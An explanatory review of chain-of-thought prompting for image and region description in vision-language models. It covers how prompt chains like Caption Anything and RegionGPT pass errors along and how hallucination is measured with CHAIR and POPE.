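# Chain-of-thought prompting for image description: methods, gains, failures and the measurement of hallucination

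## Image description, step-by-step prompting and hallucination

Image description, or captioning, is the task of describing a picture in text. People now usually do this with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. A user can ask the model for the description directly, or ask it to work in steps by naming the objects, describing one part of the picture, then placing that part in the scene. Working in steps is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write intermediate steps before its final output. The technique comes from work on arithmetic word problems, where it helped a great deal. Its value for image description is less clear, because a fluent description can still be wrong, and each extra step adds text that may contain errors.

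### Whole scene, region and context

The prompt in *Patch Matters* (2025), a method for improving captions, contains a worked example of a park. The example starts with a caption of the whole image, in which three friends sit on a bench and chat, a man jogs past, and ducks swim on a pond. It then describes individual marked regions. One rectangle contains two women on the bench, one in a blue T-shirt, with a picnic blanket nearby. Another contains a man in a green T-shirt who stands beside the bench with a water bottle and looks at the women.

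Global context is information about the whole scene that helps to interpret one part of it. The man's own rectangle shows only a man with a water bottle. The women he is looking at sit outside it, so half of the description of him depends on the rest of the picture. The example also contains an error, because the caption seats all three friends on the bench while the region description has the man standing. Only the picture could settle which is right.

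*Describe Anything* (2025) defines regional description as a formal task. The input is an image and a mask, which marks each pixel as inside or outside the region, and the output is a detailed description of that region alone. The example of the man with the bottle shows why the model has to balance local detail against context.

### From pixels to words

Open vision-language models mostly share one design, which the Qwen team at Alibaba describes in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one visual token, in a format the language model can use. The language model handles visual tokens much as it handles words. In Qwen2.5-VL, the preceding generation, the patch vectors go into the context like the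 embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

The number of image tokens limits how much detail the model receives. Qwen3-VL uses one token for each 32-by-32-pixel square, or 784 for an 896-by-896 image, according to the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Vision* guide gives one token per 28-by-28 block and a cap on the total. On the standard tier, a photograph of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 1456 by 819 before the model processes it. A face 70 pixels wide in the original is then about 27 pixels wide, less than the width of one token. Some errors start with this loss of detail, before the model generates any text.

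The writing itself goes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, gives the probability of a whole text as

$$P(\text{text} \mid V) = P(w_1 \mid V) \times P(w_2 \mid V, w_1) \times P(w_3 \mid V, w_1, w_2) \times \cdots$$

where $V$ stands for the visual tokens and $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ for the first, second and third tokens of text, with one factor for every token up to the last. At each position the model computes a probability for every item in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. So each choice depends on the picture and also on everything the model has already written, mistakes included. If the fourth sentence of a caption puts a dog in the park, the dog is part of the input to the fifth. The model can write a correction afterwards, but it cannot take the word back out.

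Attention weighs these inputs. For each new token, the attention weights over the visual tokens, the prompt and the text so far sum to one, so the same total is divided among more tokens as the text grows. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) tracked each input's share in eight open models. The image's share peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell, while the share of the model's own text kept rising. Attention weights are weak evidence of what a model uses, so the researchers also deleted all the visual tokens partway through the answer. This removed up to 59% of the input tokens with very little loss of accuracy. Their tests were reasoning problems, though, and a model describing a crowded room may need the image for longer because it still has to name objects late in the caption.

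### Hallucination, omission and the language prior

A hallucination is content in a model's text that the image does not support. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) sorts hallucinations into three types. In the park example, describing a dog that is not there is an object hallucination, giving the woman in blue a red T-shirt is an attribute hallucination, and seating the man on the bench when he is standing beside it is a relation hallucination.

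Omission is the opposite failure, in which the description leaves out something visible, such as the picnic blanket. Some researchers also count this as hallucination, and *Two Causes, Not One* (2025) calls it "omission hallucination". But the same paper reports that methods that reduce omissions often increase invented objects, which is a good reason to keep the two terms separate. In *PatchGate*, Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) require a faithful caption to be both precise and complete. The older open model they started from, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, was much more precise than complete. About 7.5% of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture (a score known as CHAIR), but it mentioned only 49.4% of the visible objects on the test's list. A caption doesn't need to list everything, and how much an omission matters depends on the reader. Visually impaired people differ on whether they prefer coverage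 or correctness, as Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) note in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*.

That 2018 paper also contains the classic illustration of how a model invents an object. A captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture without a fork. The researchers had trained two helper models, one to predict objects from the image alone and one to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the word model's top prediction for the end of the sentence was "fork". The error came from the language prior, which is how likely words are to go together regardless of what the image shows. *HalLoc* (2025) expresses this as $P(A_{\text{hal}} \mid Q) > P(A \mid Q)$, meaning that given the question but no image, the false answer is more likely than the true one.

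Current models still make similar errors. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited one essential part out of each of 452 real photographs, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout, and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly answered "not visible" for 40% to 70% of the edited photographs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%. On the unedited originals, the models were right 94% to 100% of the time. Human annotators were right on 98% of the edited photographs, but this slightly overstates human accuracy because the researchers re-edited any photograph that misled most of the annotators. The prompt asked for a short visual justification before the answer, so writing about the picture first did not eliminate the errors.

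The prior is not the only possible cause of hallucination. *NoLan* (2026) attributes invented objects to the language side of the model, because when LLaVA-1.5 invented an object, its vision encoder alone could usually tell whether the object was present. For attributes, *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) compared a model's leaning with a blank image against the signal from the real image, and found that the real image's signal better explained individual false answers. The blank-image leaning still correlated with the rate of false positives across colour words (0.42), but not across material words (0.03). Reducing invented objects would therefore not guarantee fewer wrong materials.

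### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, placed a few worked examples before a question, each with its own question, reasoning steps and answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the text spells out that 5 + 6 = 11 instead of giving only the 11. With eight such examples, the largest models of the time more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised an OpenAI model's score on the same problems from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their method calls the model twice, first to generate the reasoning and then to get an answer from the question and that reasoning.

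When Wei and colleagues had the model write only a row of dots before answering, or write the steps after the answer, it scored about the same as it did without any steps. The gain came from writing meaningful text before the answer.

Two of their other findings are relevant to image description. Small models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with no chain. On the easiest problems, which take a single step, the gains were tiny or negative. Naming an object in plain view seems closer to a one-step problem than to the problem about Roger's tennis balls, so the arithmetic results do not necessarily apply to captions. Chain-of-thought prompting is more likely to help with questions that require finding, counting and comparing things.

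Many newer models write a long chain without being asked because they learned to do so through training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how one prominent language model was trained this way, in alternating rounds of reinforcement learning and training on selected examples. According to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the rounds devoted to reasoning used fixed rules that rewarded a correct final answer, the right format and consistent language. These rules did not penalize a false sentence in the middle of the chain if the final answer was correct.

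A prompted chain, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged and lets the user choose the steps. Anyone can reorder, shorten or delete an instruction such as "List the objects, then describe the marked region", so its effect is fairly easy to isolate. To study a trained chain, researchers need two versions of a model, such as the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL.

### What a written step can add

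Let $I$ be the image, $q$ the question or instruction, $d$ a description that the model writes first, and $a$ the final answer or caption. A model that responds in one go works with P(answer | image, question), or $P(a \mid I, q)$. A model that describes first works with P(answer | image, question, description), or $P(a \mid I, q, d)$, after producing $d$ itself. Over all the descriptions it might have written, its chance of giving a particular answer is

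$$P_{\text{steps}}(a \mid I, q) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid I, q)\, P(a \mid I, q, d)$$

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, give a general form for multi-step chains in which the answer depends only on the last step. This assumption is too strong for a vision-language model, which normally still has the visual tokens in context when it answers.

The model generates the description from the image, the question and its own weights, all of which it also has when it answers directly, so the description adds no new information about the image. An ideal reader would do equally well without it. Real models can still gain, because a description such as "the man's T-shirt is green" puts information spread across visual tokens into a few words that later text can use directly. They can also do worse, because they condition the answer on a false description just as they would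 on a true one.

A small drop in description accuracy can turn a helpful description step into a harmful one. As an invented example, suppose a model describes the relevant detail correctly 90% of the time, then answers correctly 95% of the time after a correct description and 20% of the time after a wrong one. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, which beats a model that answers directly with 0.85. If only 80% of the descriptions are correct, accuracy falls to 0.80 and the step does harm. Much depends on the 20% figure, which measures how well the model can recover from a wrong description by going back to the image. When the final output is itself a description, the model may not recover at all, because the error can pass straight into the caption.

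When a model describes an image step by step, the written steps may help it draw more on the visual tokens, or they may give it more text to rely on. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) found signs of both in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* They had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count objects of a given colour in computer-drawn scenes and blocked its access to the visual tokens at different points. Blocking access after the model had processed the question did not make direct answers less accurate. Step-by-step answers did lose accuracy, most of all when the block came at the very start. The loss was about two thirds as large when the block came after 32 tokens, and small when it came after 64. The model was evidently still using the image while it wrote its steps.

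Then the researchers supplied a list of every object with its colour, and the loss disappeared. The same list without the colours did not prevent the loss. With the needed facts in text, the model could do without the image. The lists came from the program that drew the scenes, so every colour was correct, which cannot be assumed of a description the model writes itself. On real photographs the model drew on the image for longer, but in a counting test its step-by-step answers were no more accurate than its direct ones.

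## Demonstrations: prompts that join a region to the whole image

A model asked to describe one object in a photograph may describe something else if it is given the whole image, and it loses the global context if it is given only a tight crop. Since 2023 several teams have tried to solve this by chaining prompts, so that the model's text about one view of the image becomes part of the prompt for another. Some chains start with the object and others with the whole scene. Most of the evidence for them consists of demonstrations, which explain how the chain works and illustrate it with a few pictures.

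### Object first: Caption Anything

*Caption Anything* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines three existing models into a captioning system without training any of them. The user clicks on an object, draws a box around it or traces over it with the mouse, and SAM, a segmentation model, turns that input into a mask. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the masked object. ChatGPT then rewrites the caption in the length, language or tone the user asked for.

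The middle stage is a chain of two calls to BLIP-2, which the researchers call a "visual chain-of-thought". For the naming call, the system keeps the pixels inside the mask, paints the rest of the picture white and asks what the object is. For the caption call, it supplies the name that BLIP-2 has just written, together with a crop of the original picture, background included. Let $I_{\text{white}}$ be the whitened picture, $I_{\text{crop}}$ the crop, $q_{\text{name}}$ the question about the object's category, $n$ the name and $a$ the caption. The calls are then

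$$n \sim P(n \mid I_{\text{white}}, q_{\text{name}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \sim P(a \mid I_{\text{crop}}, n)$$

where $\sim$ means that the model generates the text on the left from the probabilities on the right.

The researchers removed the background because they had found that it easily distorted captions of the object. If a cup stands in front of a dog, the dog may fill most of the crop, and a captioner given only the crop has little evidence that the user clicked on the cup. On a white background, the cup is the only thing left to name. But this also removes context, such as the table under the cup or the hand around it, and some objects are hard to recognise without context. *Describe Anything* reports that general models often fail to identify an object from a masked or cropped picture alone, and sometimes refuse to describe it. The researchers therefore restore the background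 once the object has been named.

The name adds information here because the two calls use different pictures, whereas a description written from the same image as the answer adds none. The name helps the captioner identify the object the user chose, though imperfectly. If the crop contains two dogs, the word "dog" does not distinguish between them.

The evidence for the chain is a figure of selected examples comparing captions written with and without the naming call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the chain keeps captions on the chosen object and brings out more of its details. The examples show that a background can draw a caption away from its object and that naming the object first can bring it back, but not how often either happens. The researchers did not count how many captions got better or worse, and they give no hallucination rate. A chain that added a false detail to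 one in five captions could have produced the same figure. Measuring these rates requires controlled comparisons, such as those for Patch Matters and for prompts that list objects before describing them.

The final stage adds another risk, because ChatGPT receives the caption and the style instructions but not the image. To describe a whole image in a paragraph, the system segments everything in it, captions each object through the chain, reads any visible text with a separate tool and has ChatGPT merge the results. One published paragraph describes a bed in detail and then adds that "no other objects or details are visible in the image". ChatGPT could not have known this from a list of captions, since an object missing from the list may still be in the image.

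### Scene first: RegionGPT

Guo, De Mello and colleagues (2024), in *RegionGPT*, worked in the opposite order because they had a different purpose, which was to produce long region descriptions for training a new model. The descriptions in existing datasets were short, averaging 8.46 words in one of the better-known ones. The team used LLaVA to write longer ones, but when they gave it a crop, the captions were often wrong because the surroundings were missing. LLaVA could take only one image at a time, so they added a caption of the whole image to the prompt.

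LLaVA first describes the whole image in detail. The researchers then paste that description into a new prompt after the words "In the context of the entire image", attach the crop, and ask for a detailed description of the close-up. Even so, LLaVA often got the region wrong because it misidentified the object. The researchers therefore added the object's class name, which human annotators had already supplied for the dataset. With $g$ for the scene caption and $n_{\text{human}}$ for the annotators' name, the finished chain is

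$$g \sim P(g \mid I, q_{\text{scene}}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad a \sim P(a \mid I_{\text{crop}}, g, n_{\text{human}})$$

People thus did the naming that Caption Anything leaves to the captioner.

The paper uses a photograph of a man feeding two large dogs in a kitchen to show what each ingredient contributes. The region is a carpet.

| Text in the prompt besides the request | LLaVA's description of the region |
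|---|---|
| Nothing | A decorative item, possibly a plaque or an artwork, with Arabic writing |
| Class name | A brown carpet with a rug on top, which has a design and a border |
| Scene caption | The man, the kitchen and the two dogs |
| Scene caption and class name | A brown, rectangular carpet, soft and possibly woven, in a traditional style that suits the kitchen |

With only the scene caption, LLaVA copied it almost word for word and did not describe the region. This is the clearest case in these demonstrations of the model following earlier text instead of the image. The caption could not have identified the region anyway, since it lists a refrigerator, an oven, a sink, a cup and a spoon but no carpet.

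Guo and colleagues present the last row as the success, and it is better than the caption describing a plaque with Arabic writing. But it doesn't mention a border or a design, as LLaVA did when given only the class name. The extra context may have made the caption lose some true detail, though only the photograph could settle whether the border and design are there. The remark about suiting the kitchen can hardly have come from a close-up of a carpet.

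The researchers ran this chain over about 213,000 images and got 1.5 million region captions averaging 87 words. They then discarded captions that matched their regions poorly according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture. They tested the model they had trained, not the captions themselves. On the hardest version of POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, RegionGPT answered 85.7% correctly against 73.3% for LLaVA. It answered yes less often, so it wrongly confirmed fewer absent objects but also missed somewhat more of the objects that were present, finding 78% against LLaVA's 85%. The result cannot be credited to the chain, because the training also included several human-annotated datasets.

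A trace of the prompt seems to remain in the trained model. When asked about a basketball in a whole photograph, RegionGPT wrote that the ball looked deflated "in the close-up view", although the question had not mentioned a close-up.

### Where an early mistake travels

To compare the two orders, suppose a photograph shows a café terrace after rain. A closed black umbrella with a curved handle leans against an empty chair, and a dark rucksack lies under a table some way off. The user clicks on the umbrella.

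In the object-first order, the system paints out the wet paving and the chair. The thin dark shape that remains looks like a walking stick, and the captioner may name it as one. The caption call then combines the words "walking stick" with a crop that shows the umbrella, the chair and the puddles. The captioner may detect the folded fabric and correct the error. If it does not, the walking stick becomes the subject of the sentence and may lead the captioner to hallucinate a second detail that fits it, such as the customer in "A walking stick leans against the chair of an elderly customer."

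In the scene-first order, the model sees the wet terrace and is much more likely to recognise an umbrella. But if it mistakes the rucksack for a sleeping dog, the dog goes into the scene caption, which then goes into the prompt for the umbrella. The region description may then read "A closed black umbrella leans against a chair near a sleeping dog." In the RegionGPT pipeline, the prompt no longer includes the whole photograph at this point, and the rucksack lies outside the crop, so the model has nothing to check the dog against. A wrong name is easier to catch in Caption Anything, because the object appears again in the crop.

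The orders also differ in how far one mistake can spread when a system describes many regions of the same picture. Take ten regions per picture and some made-up rates:

- In the object-first chain, the naming call gets 10% of names wrong and the caption call fails to correct 60% of those. That makes 10 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 wrong descriptions per picture.
- In the scene-first chain, one scene caption in five contains a false object, and each region description repeats it 30% of the time. That makes 0.2 × 10 × 0.3 = 0.6 wrong descriptions per picture as well.

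The two chains make the same number of errors on average, but the scene-first chain concentrates them in fewer pictures. The object-first chain scatters its errors, so only about 54% of pictures have none. The scene-first chain leaves about 81% of pictures free of error and repeats the same false object roughly three times in each of the others. Three region descriptions that all mention a dog look like three pieces of evidence for a dog, but they all derive from one sentence, so comparing them would not expose the error.

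Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RegionReasoner*, trained the scene-first order into a model with reinforcement learning. In each turn of a dialogue the model writes a caption of the scene, a caption of the region under discussion, a passage of reasoning and finally the location of the object that the user asked about. One of the training rewards depends on how many keywords from the scene caption reappear in the reasoning:

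$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{keywords that the scene caption and the reasoning share}}{\text{keywords in the scene caption}}$$

This reward term is meant to stop the reasoning from drifting away from the scene. But if the scene caption for the café terrace had the keywords "terrace", "table", "chair" and "dog", the reasoning would earn 4/4 for repeating all four and 3/4 for leaving out the dog, whether or not the dog exists. Other rewards depend on the correct location, so the training as a whole does not favour false scenes.

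Sun and colleagues tested the model on dialogues in which later questions build on the model's own earlier answers, so early errors can carry forward. Its advantage over other models was largest in the later turns. But they measured how accurately it located objects, and a model can locate the right chair and still describe the terrace wrongly.

### Steps within one reply: Caption Anything in Video

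*Caption Anything in Video* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to captioning one object throughout a video clip. A segmentation model tracks the object, and another model divides the clip into events, giving each a start time, an end time and a rough caption. The captioner, InternVL-2.5 with 8 billion parameters, then receives the list of events, a step-by-step prompt and the clip with the object highlighted.

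This chain fits into a single reply. The captioner fills in a form with headings for the highlighted object, its attributes, its actions, its statuses, the other objects it interacts with, its surroundings and the events that involve it. It then writes the final paragraph, in which every sentence must have the highlighted object as its subject. The prompt includes a warning that the event captions have accurate times but may be about something else in the clip. The video stays in the context while the model writes, so the model can go back to the frames at any point, which LLaVA could not do in RegionGPT's pipeline. However, the form has no option for leaving a heading empty. A model describing an object that touches nothing still has to put something under "All other objects interacted with", which encourages it to invent an interaction.

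Tang and colleagues compare captions with and without the steps on two clips. The first clip shows a man performing on a stage. The caption with the steps describes him in a light-coloured shirt and light-coloured trousers, doing flips and handstands while holding a rope, and gives times for each stretch of action. The caption without the steps describes him in a light-coloured shirt and dark trousers, performing a martial arts routine. The researchers judge the step-by-step caption better because it is more detailed and more precise about time. They do not discuss the trousers, although at least one of the captions must be wrong about them and it is unclear which.

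In the second clip, a woman lifts a barbell, and the captions agree on what she does. The step-by-step version adds her blue knee sleeves, the gym and the timings. These details may come mostly from the prompt's template for the final paragraph, which has slots for attributes, surroundings and time intervals, rather than from the intermediate steps. A direct prompt with the same template might produce the same details. The paper compares captions for only these two clips and reports no scores or error counts for them.

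The paper also gives separate examples of an error that arises before any step, from the way the region is highlighted. The researchers highlighted a blue plastic cup in seven ways and had the captioner describe it without the steps or the event list. Boxes and polygons around the cup gave the most accurate descriptions. When they covered it with a block of colour or a translucent mask, the captioner called it pink or red. A careful list of attributes would not help, since the captioner would be describing a tinted cup. The paper's step-by-step prompt refers to a coloured box and a blue mask.

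*VoCap* (Uijlings, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, used a similar prompt on a much larger scale, having Gemini 1.5 Pro caption 170,000 objects in 50,000 videos. The prompt asked Gemini to describe the object, then its visual properties, then what it does, and finally to write a caption consistent with those answers. The researchers drew a red outline around each object, but Gemini still sometimes described things in the background, so they blurred the background as well. The Caption Anything team had painted backgrounds white to address the same problem in a far weaker model. For *VoCap*'s validation set, people wrote three captions for each object, to keep the biases of any vision-language model out of the test.

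### Context inside the network: Describe Anything

*LMMs Meet Object-Centric Vision* groups Describe Anything with Caption Anything as work on detailed region description.

The 2026 survey credits *Describe Anything* with joining local detail to global context, but the method writes no intermediate text. Its model receives the full image and a crop around the masked region, each with its own mask. To make the crop, the system draws a box around the region and triples the box's width and height, so the crop can cover up to nine times the box's area.

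The context from the full image enters through gated cross-attention. Let $h$ be the features of the crop at some layer of the vision encoder and $z$ the features of the full image. The network computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(\gamma) \cdot \text{CrossAttn}(h, z)$$

Cross-attention lets each patch of the crop collect information from the patches of the full image, weighted by relevance. The gate $\gamma$ starts at zero, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$, before training the network behaves exactly like the original one. As training moves $\gamma$ away from zero, the network uses more of the collected information. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it adds about 46% of that information to the crop's own features. Every block of the encoder has similar gates.

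This design has no scene caption that could add a nonexistent dog to the prompt, but the user can no longer read the intermediate step and correct it. The researchers still relied on a chain to write their training data, using a prompt much like Caption Anything's. They gave a general model a cut-out of the object, a crop with its surroundings and a human-written label, all in one prompt, and asked for a detailed description. They report that existing models did poorly without the label, which the finished model never receives.

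The paper does compare the model with prompted ones, on DLC-Bench, a test of 892 questions about 100 image regions that the same team created. A language model checks each description for details that should be there (positive questions) and details that should not (negative questions). Describe Anything averaged 67.3%, against 61.5% for GPT-4o, 62.5% for o1 and 55.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models of early 2025. RegionGPT scored 27.2%. Describe Anything led GPT-4o by 8.9 points on the positive questions and 2.6 on the negative ones, so its advantage came more from including correct details than from avoiding false ones.

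The prompted models' scores depended heavily on how the researchers marked the region. GPT-4o scored 61.5% with a cut-out and a crop, but 17.1% with Set-of-Mark, a method that draws numbered marks on the image. The researchers suggest that the marks blend into busy scenes and hide parts of the object. None of the prompted models used a two-call chain like Caption Anything's, so the comparison doesn't show whether one would have narrowed the gap.

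Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grasp Any Region* that Describe Anything still makes too little use of context. For example, it described a frog-shaped slipper as a real frog, a failure that *Describe Anything* also reports. They rescored the model on DLC-Bench at 64.5%, compared with 67.9% for their own 1-billion-parameter model. In another test, they asked whether a marked region was a physical object or something like a reflection in a mirror, which nobody can tell from the region alone. Describe Anything answered 36.1% of these 61 questions correctly and GPT-4o 60.2%. Part of the difference is probably because Describe Anything's developers trained it to describe regions rather than to answer questions.

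Both teams also trained variants of their models with different inputs, and they got conflicting results for the full image. The table gives average scores on DLC-Bench. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, partly because Wang, Wang and colleagues used a judge that could see a crop of the image.

| Input | *Describe Anything* | Wang, Wang and colleagues, PerceptionLM-1B | The same, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The same, InternVL3-2B |
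|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop only | 60.1 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 65.6 |
| Crop, with the full image through cross-attention | 63.2 | 68.8 | 55.7 | 68.8 |
| Crop and full image side by side | 42.4 | 77.4 | 62.1 | 70.3 |

Cross-attention helped in three of the four cases. Placing the full image beside the crop was the worst option for one team. For the other team, it was the best of these three options with every base model it tried. This may be partly because the second team encoded the full image in up to 16 tiles, which gave its models a much sharper view of the scene.

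In *Describe Anything*, a wider crop alone scored 65.4%, and adding the full image through cross-attention raised this to 67.3%. The gain came entirely from the positive questions, where the score rose from 47.3% to 52.3%, while the score on the negative questions fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. The extra context made descriptions richer but, if anything, slightly more likely to include details that should have been left out. The 1.4-point drop on 100 regions could easily be noise, but the result doesn't support the idea that more context reduces invented content.

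*Actor as Its Own Critic* (2026) later reached the same level without the special training data by rewarding a model for consistency between describing a region and locating it.

*Actor as Its Own Critic* reports that this raised a base model from 61.9% to 67.7% on DLC-Bench, although the model had not been trained on the 1.5 million region captions used to train Describe Anything. Describing regions also remains difficult for general models. In an example from *Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026), the mask covers a whole spoon, but Qwen3-VL describes the handle and not the bowl.

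## How hallucination in a description is measured

Until 2018, researchers mostly scored a caption by how closely its wording matched captions that people had written for the same picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that CIDEr, one of the best-known of these scores, could favor a caption that mentioned an object not in the picture. One model wrote that a woman was talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench. The picture contained no bench, but this caption scored 0.87, while another caption that mentioned only the woman and her phone scored 0.54. In one case, training a model directly on CIDEr raised its score by about 9%, but also raised the share of its captions with an invented object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

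Detecting hallucinations in a description requires a record of what the picture contains. That record may come from human labels or from another model, and gaps in it cause errors in the score.

### CHAIR: counting objects against labels

Rohrbach and colleagues designed CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) around MSCOCO, or COCO for short, a large collection of photographs. Annotators had outlined and labelled objects of 80 kinds in these photographs and had written several captions for each one. CHAIR uses both the labels and the captions:

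1. A program splits the model's caption into words and turns plurals into singulars.
2. It looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. A special rule covers two-word names, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog.
3. It lists the objects in the photograph by combining the labels with any objects that the same word matching finds in the human captions.
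4. It marks as hallucinated every object in the model's caption that is missing from this list.

Step 3 needs both sources because each has gaps. COCO has labels for dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table, which has no label. Captions leave out many labelled objects. Using only one source gave higher hallucination rates, which the researchers judged incorrect.

The two scores are

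$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

Captions in 2018 were one sentence long, so counting sentences was the same as counting captions. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of these captions contained a hallucinated object. Vision-language models write whole paragraphs, and later papers count captions rather than sentences. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines CHAIR-S as the share of captions with at least one false object, so a single mistake in ten sentences makes the whole caption count as hallucinated.

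### Why shorter captions score better

If three captions name 5, 8 and 12 objects, of which 0, 1 and 3 are false, CHAIR-I is 4 out of 25, or 16%. Two of the three captions contain a false object, so CHAIR-S is 67%. If the captions had ten sentences in all and the four false objects were in four different sentences, the original version of CHAIR-S would be 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Now suppose a limit stops every caption after its sixth object. The false object came seventh in the 8-object caption, and the false ones came sixth, ninth and eleventh in the 12-object caption. Suppose also that the three photographs contain 30 listed objects in total.

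| Measure | Full captions | Stopped after six objects |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-I | 4/25 = 16% | 1/17 = 6% |
| CHAIR-S | 2/3 = 67% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Listed objects correctly named | 21/30 = 70% | 16/30 = 53% |

The model's CHAIR scores improve because it writes less, not because its vision has changed. The shorter description leaves out the three false objects, but also five correct ones.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect on a real model in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*. They had a LLaVA model describe 500 COCO photographs, first with a limit of 64 tokens and then with a limit of 512. With the higher limit, CHAIR-S rose from 21.0% to 46.2% and CHAIR-I from 6.2% to 12.9%. The share of visible objects that the captions mentioned also rose, from 66.3% to 80.3%.

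The prompt's wording can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues asked five models for "a short caption of the image" and then for "a brief description of the given image". The requests mean nearly the same thing, but most of the models wrote much more for the second.

| Model | Length, short caption | CHAIR-I | Length, brief description | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 14.8% | 98.5 | 30.2% |
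| LLaVA | 64.3 | 10.5% | 90.7 | 18.8% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 11.1% | 45.7 | 18.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 6.7% | 116.2 | 9.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 2.6% | 7.5 | 2.5% |

LLaVA scored better than MultiModal-GPT with one prompt and worse with the other. InstructBLIP looks the most reliable of the five, but it wrote only seven or eight words with either prompt. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) found that InstructBLIP's hallucination rate rose about tenfold when it wrote long captions. Length does not fully explain the differences in hallucination, though, since MiniGPT-4's captions became almost five times as long while its CHAIR-I rose by only about a third.

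Researchers usually control for caption length with a fixed token limit, but they have not settled on one. Xing and colleagues use 64 and 512, and *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses 140, also with 500 COCO photographs and a request for a detailed description. CHAIR scores from papers with different limits are not comparable. A high limit also does little to make lengths equal. With a 512-token limit, a version of LLaVA trained on human feedback wrote captions about 21% longer than the ordinary version's and still had a lower CHAIR-I (10.5% against 12.9%). For reasoning-trained models, a score called RH-AUC instead tracks accuracy as the reasoning gets longer.

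Step-by-step prompts change both the wording of the request and the amount of text the model writes, so a reported rise or fall in CHAIR could come entirely from length. To rule this out, a reader needs captions of matched length or a count of correct objects alongside CHAIR. The score also depends on which text the researchers evaluated, since a list written as an intermediate step contains many object names that may never reach the final caption.

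### POPE: asking about one object at a time

Li and colleagues proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to get around wording and length. POPE asks the model questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" and checks for yes or no. The researchers took 500 COCO photographs and wrote six questions for each, half about objects that were present and half about objects that were not. The test has three versions, called splits, which differ in how they choose the absent objects:

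- **Random:** any object that is not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the dataset as a whole.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with the ones in the photograph, such as a fork where there is a plate.

The harder splits target a pattern the researchers had found in captions, where roughly half of the objects that models invented were among COCO's ten most common kinds.

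InstructBLIP, for example, had an accuracy of 88.7% on the random split, 81.4% on the popular one and 74.4% on the adversarial one. It answered 93.9% of the questions about present objects correctly on the first two splits and 93.3% on the adversarial one. Nearly all of the decline came from questions about absent objects. The published figures imply that the model wrongly said these objects were present about 16%, 31% and 45% of the time, respectively.

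POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 can be misleadingly high for a model that answers "yes" to everything. Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so such a model has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The researchers therefore also report the share of "yes" answers. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial splits, and LLaVA answered "yes" to 99.1% of the adversarial ones.

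LLaVA answered yes to almost every POPE question, which weakens the paper's argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. The researchers tried four wordings of each test on LLaVA. Its CHAIR-I ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%, while its POPE F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7%. But with so many yes answers, its F1 could hardly move away from 66.7% whatever the wording. A model with more balanced answers would have made a better test.

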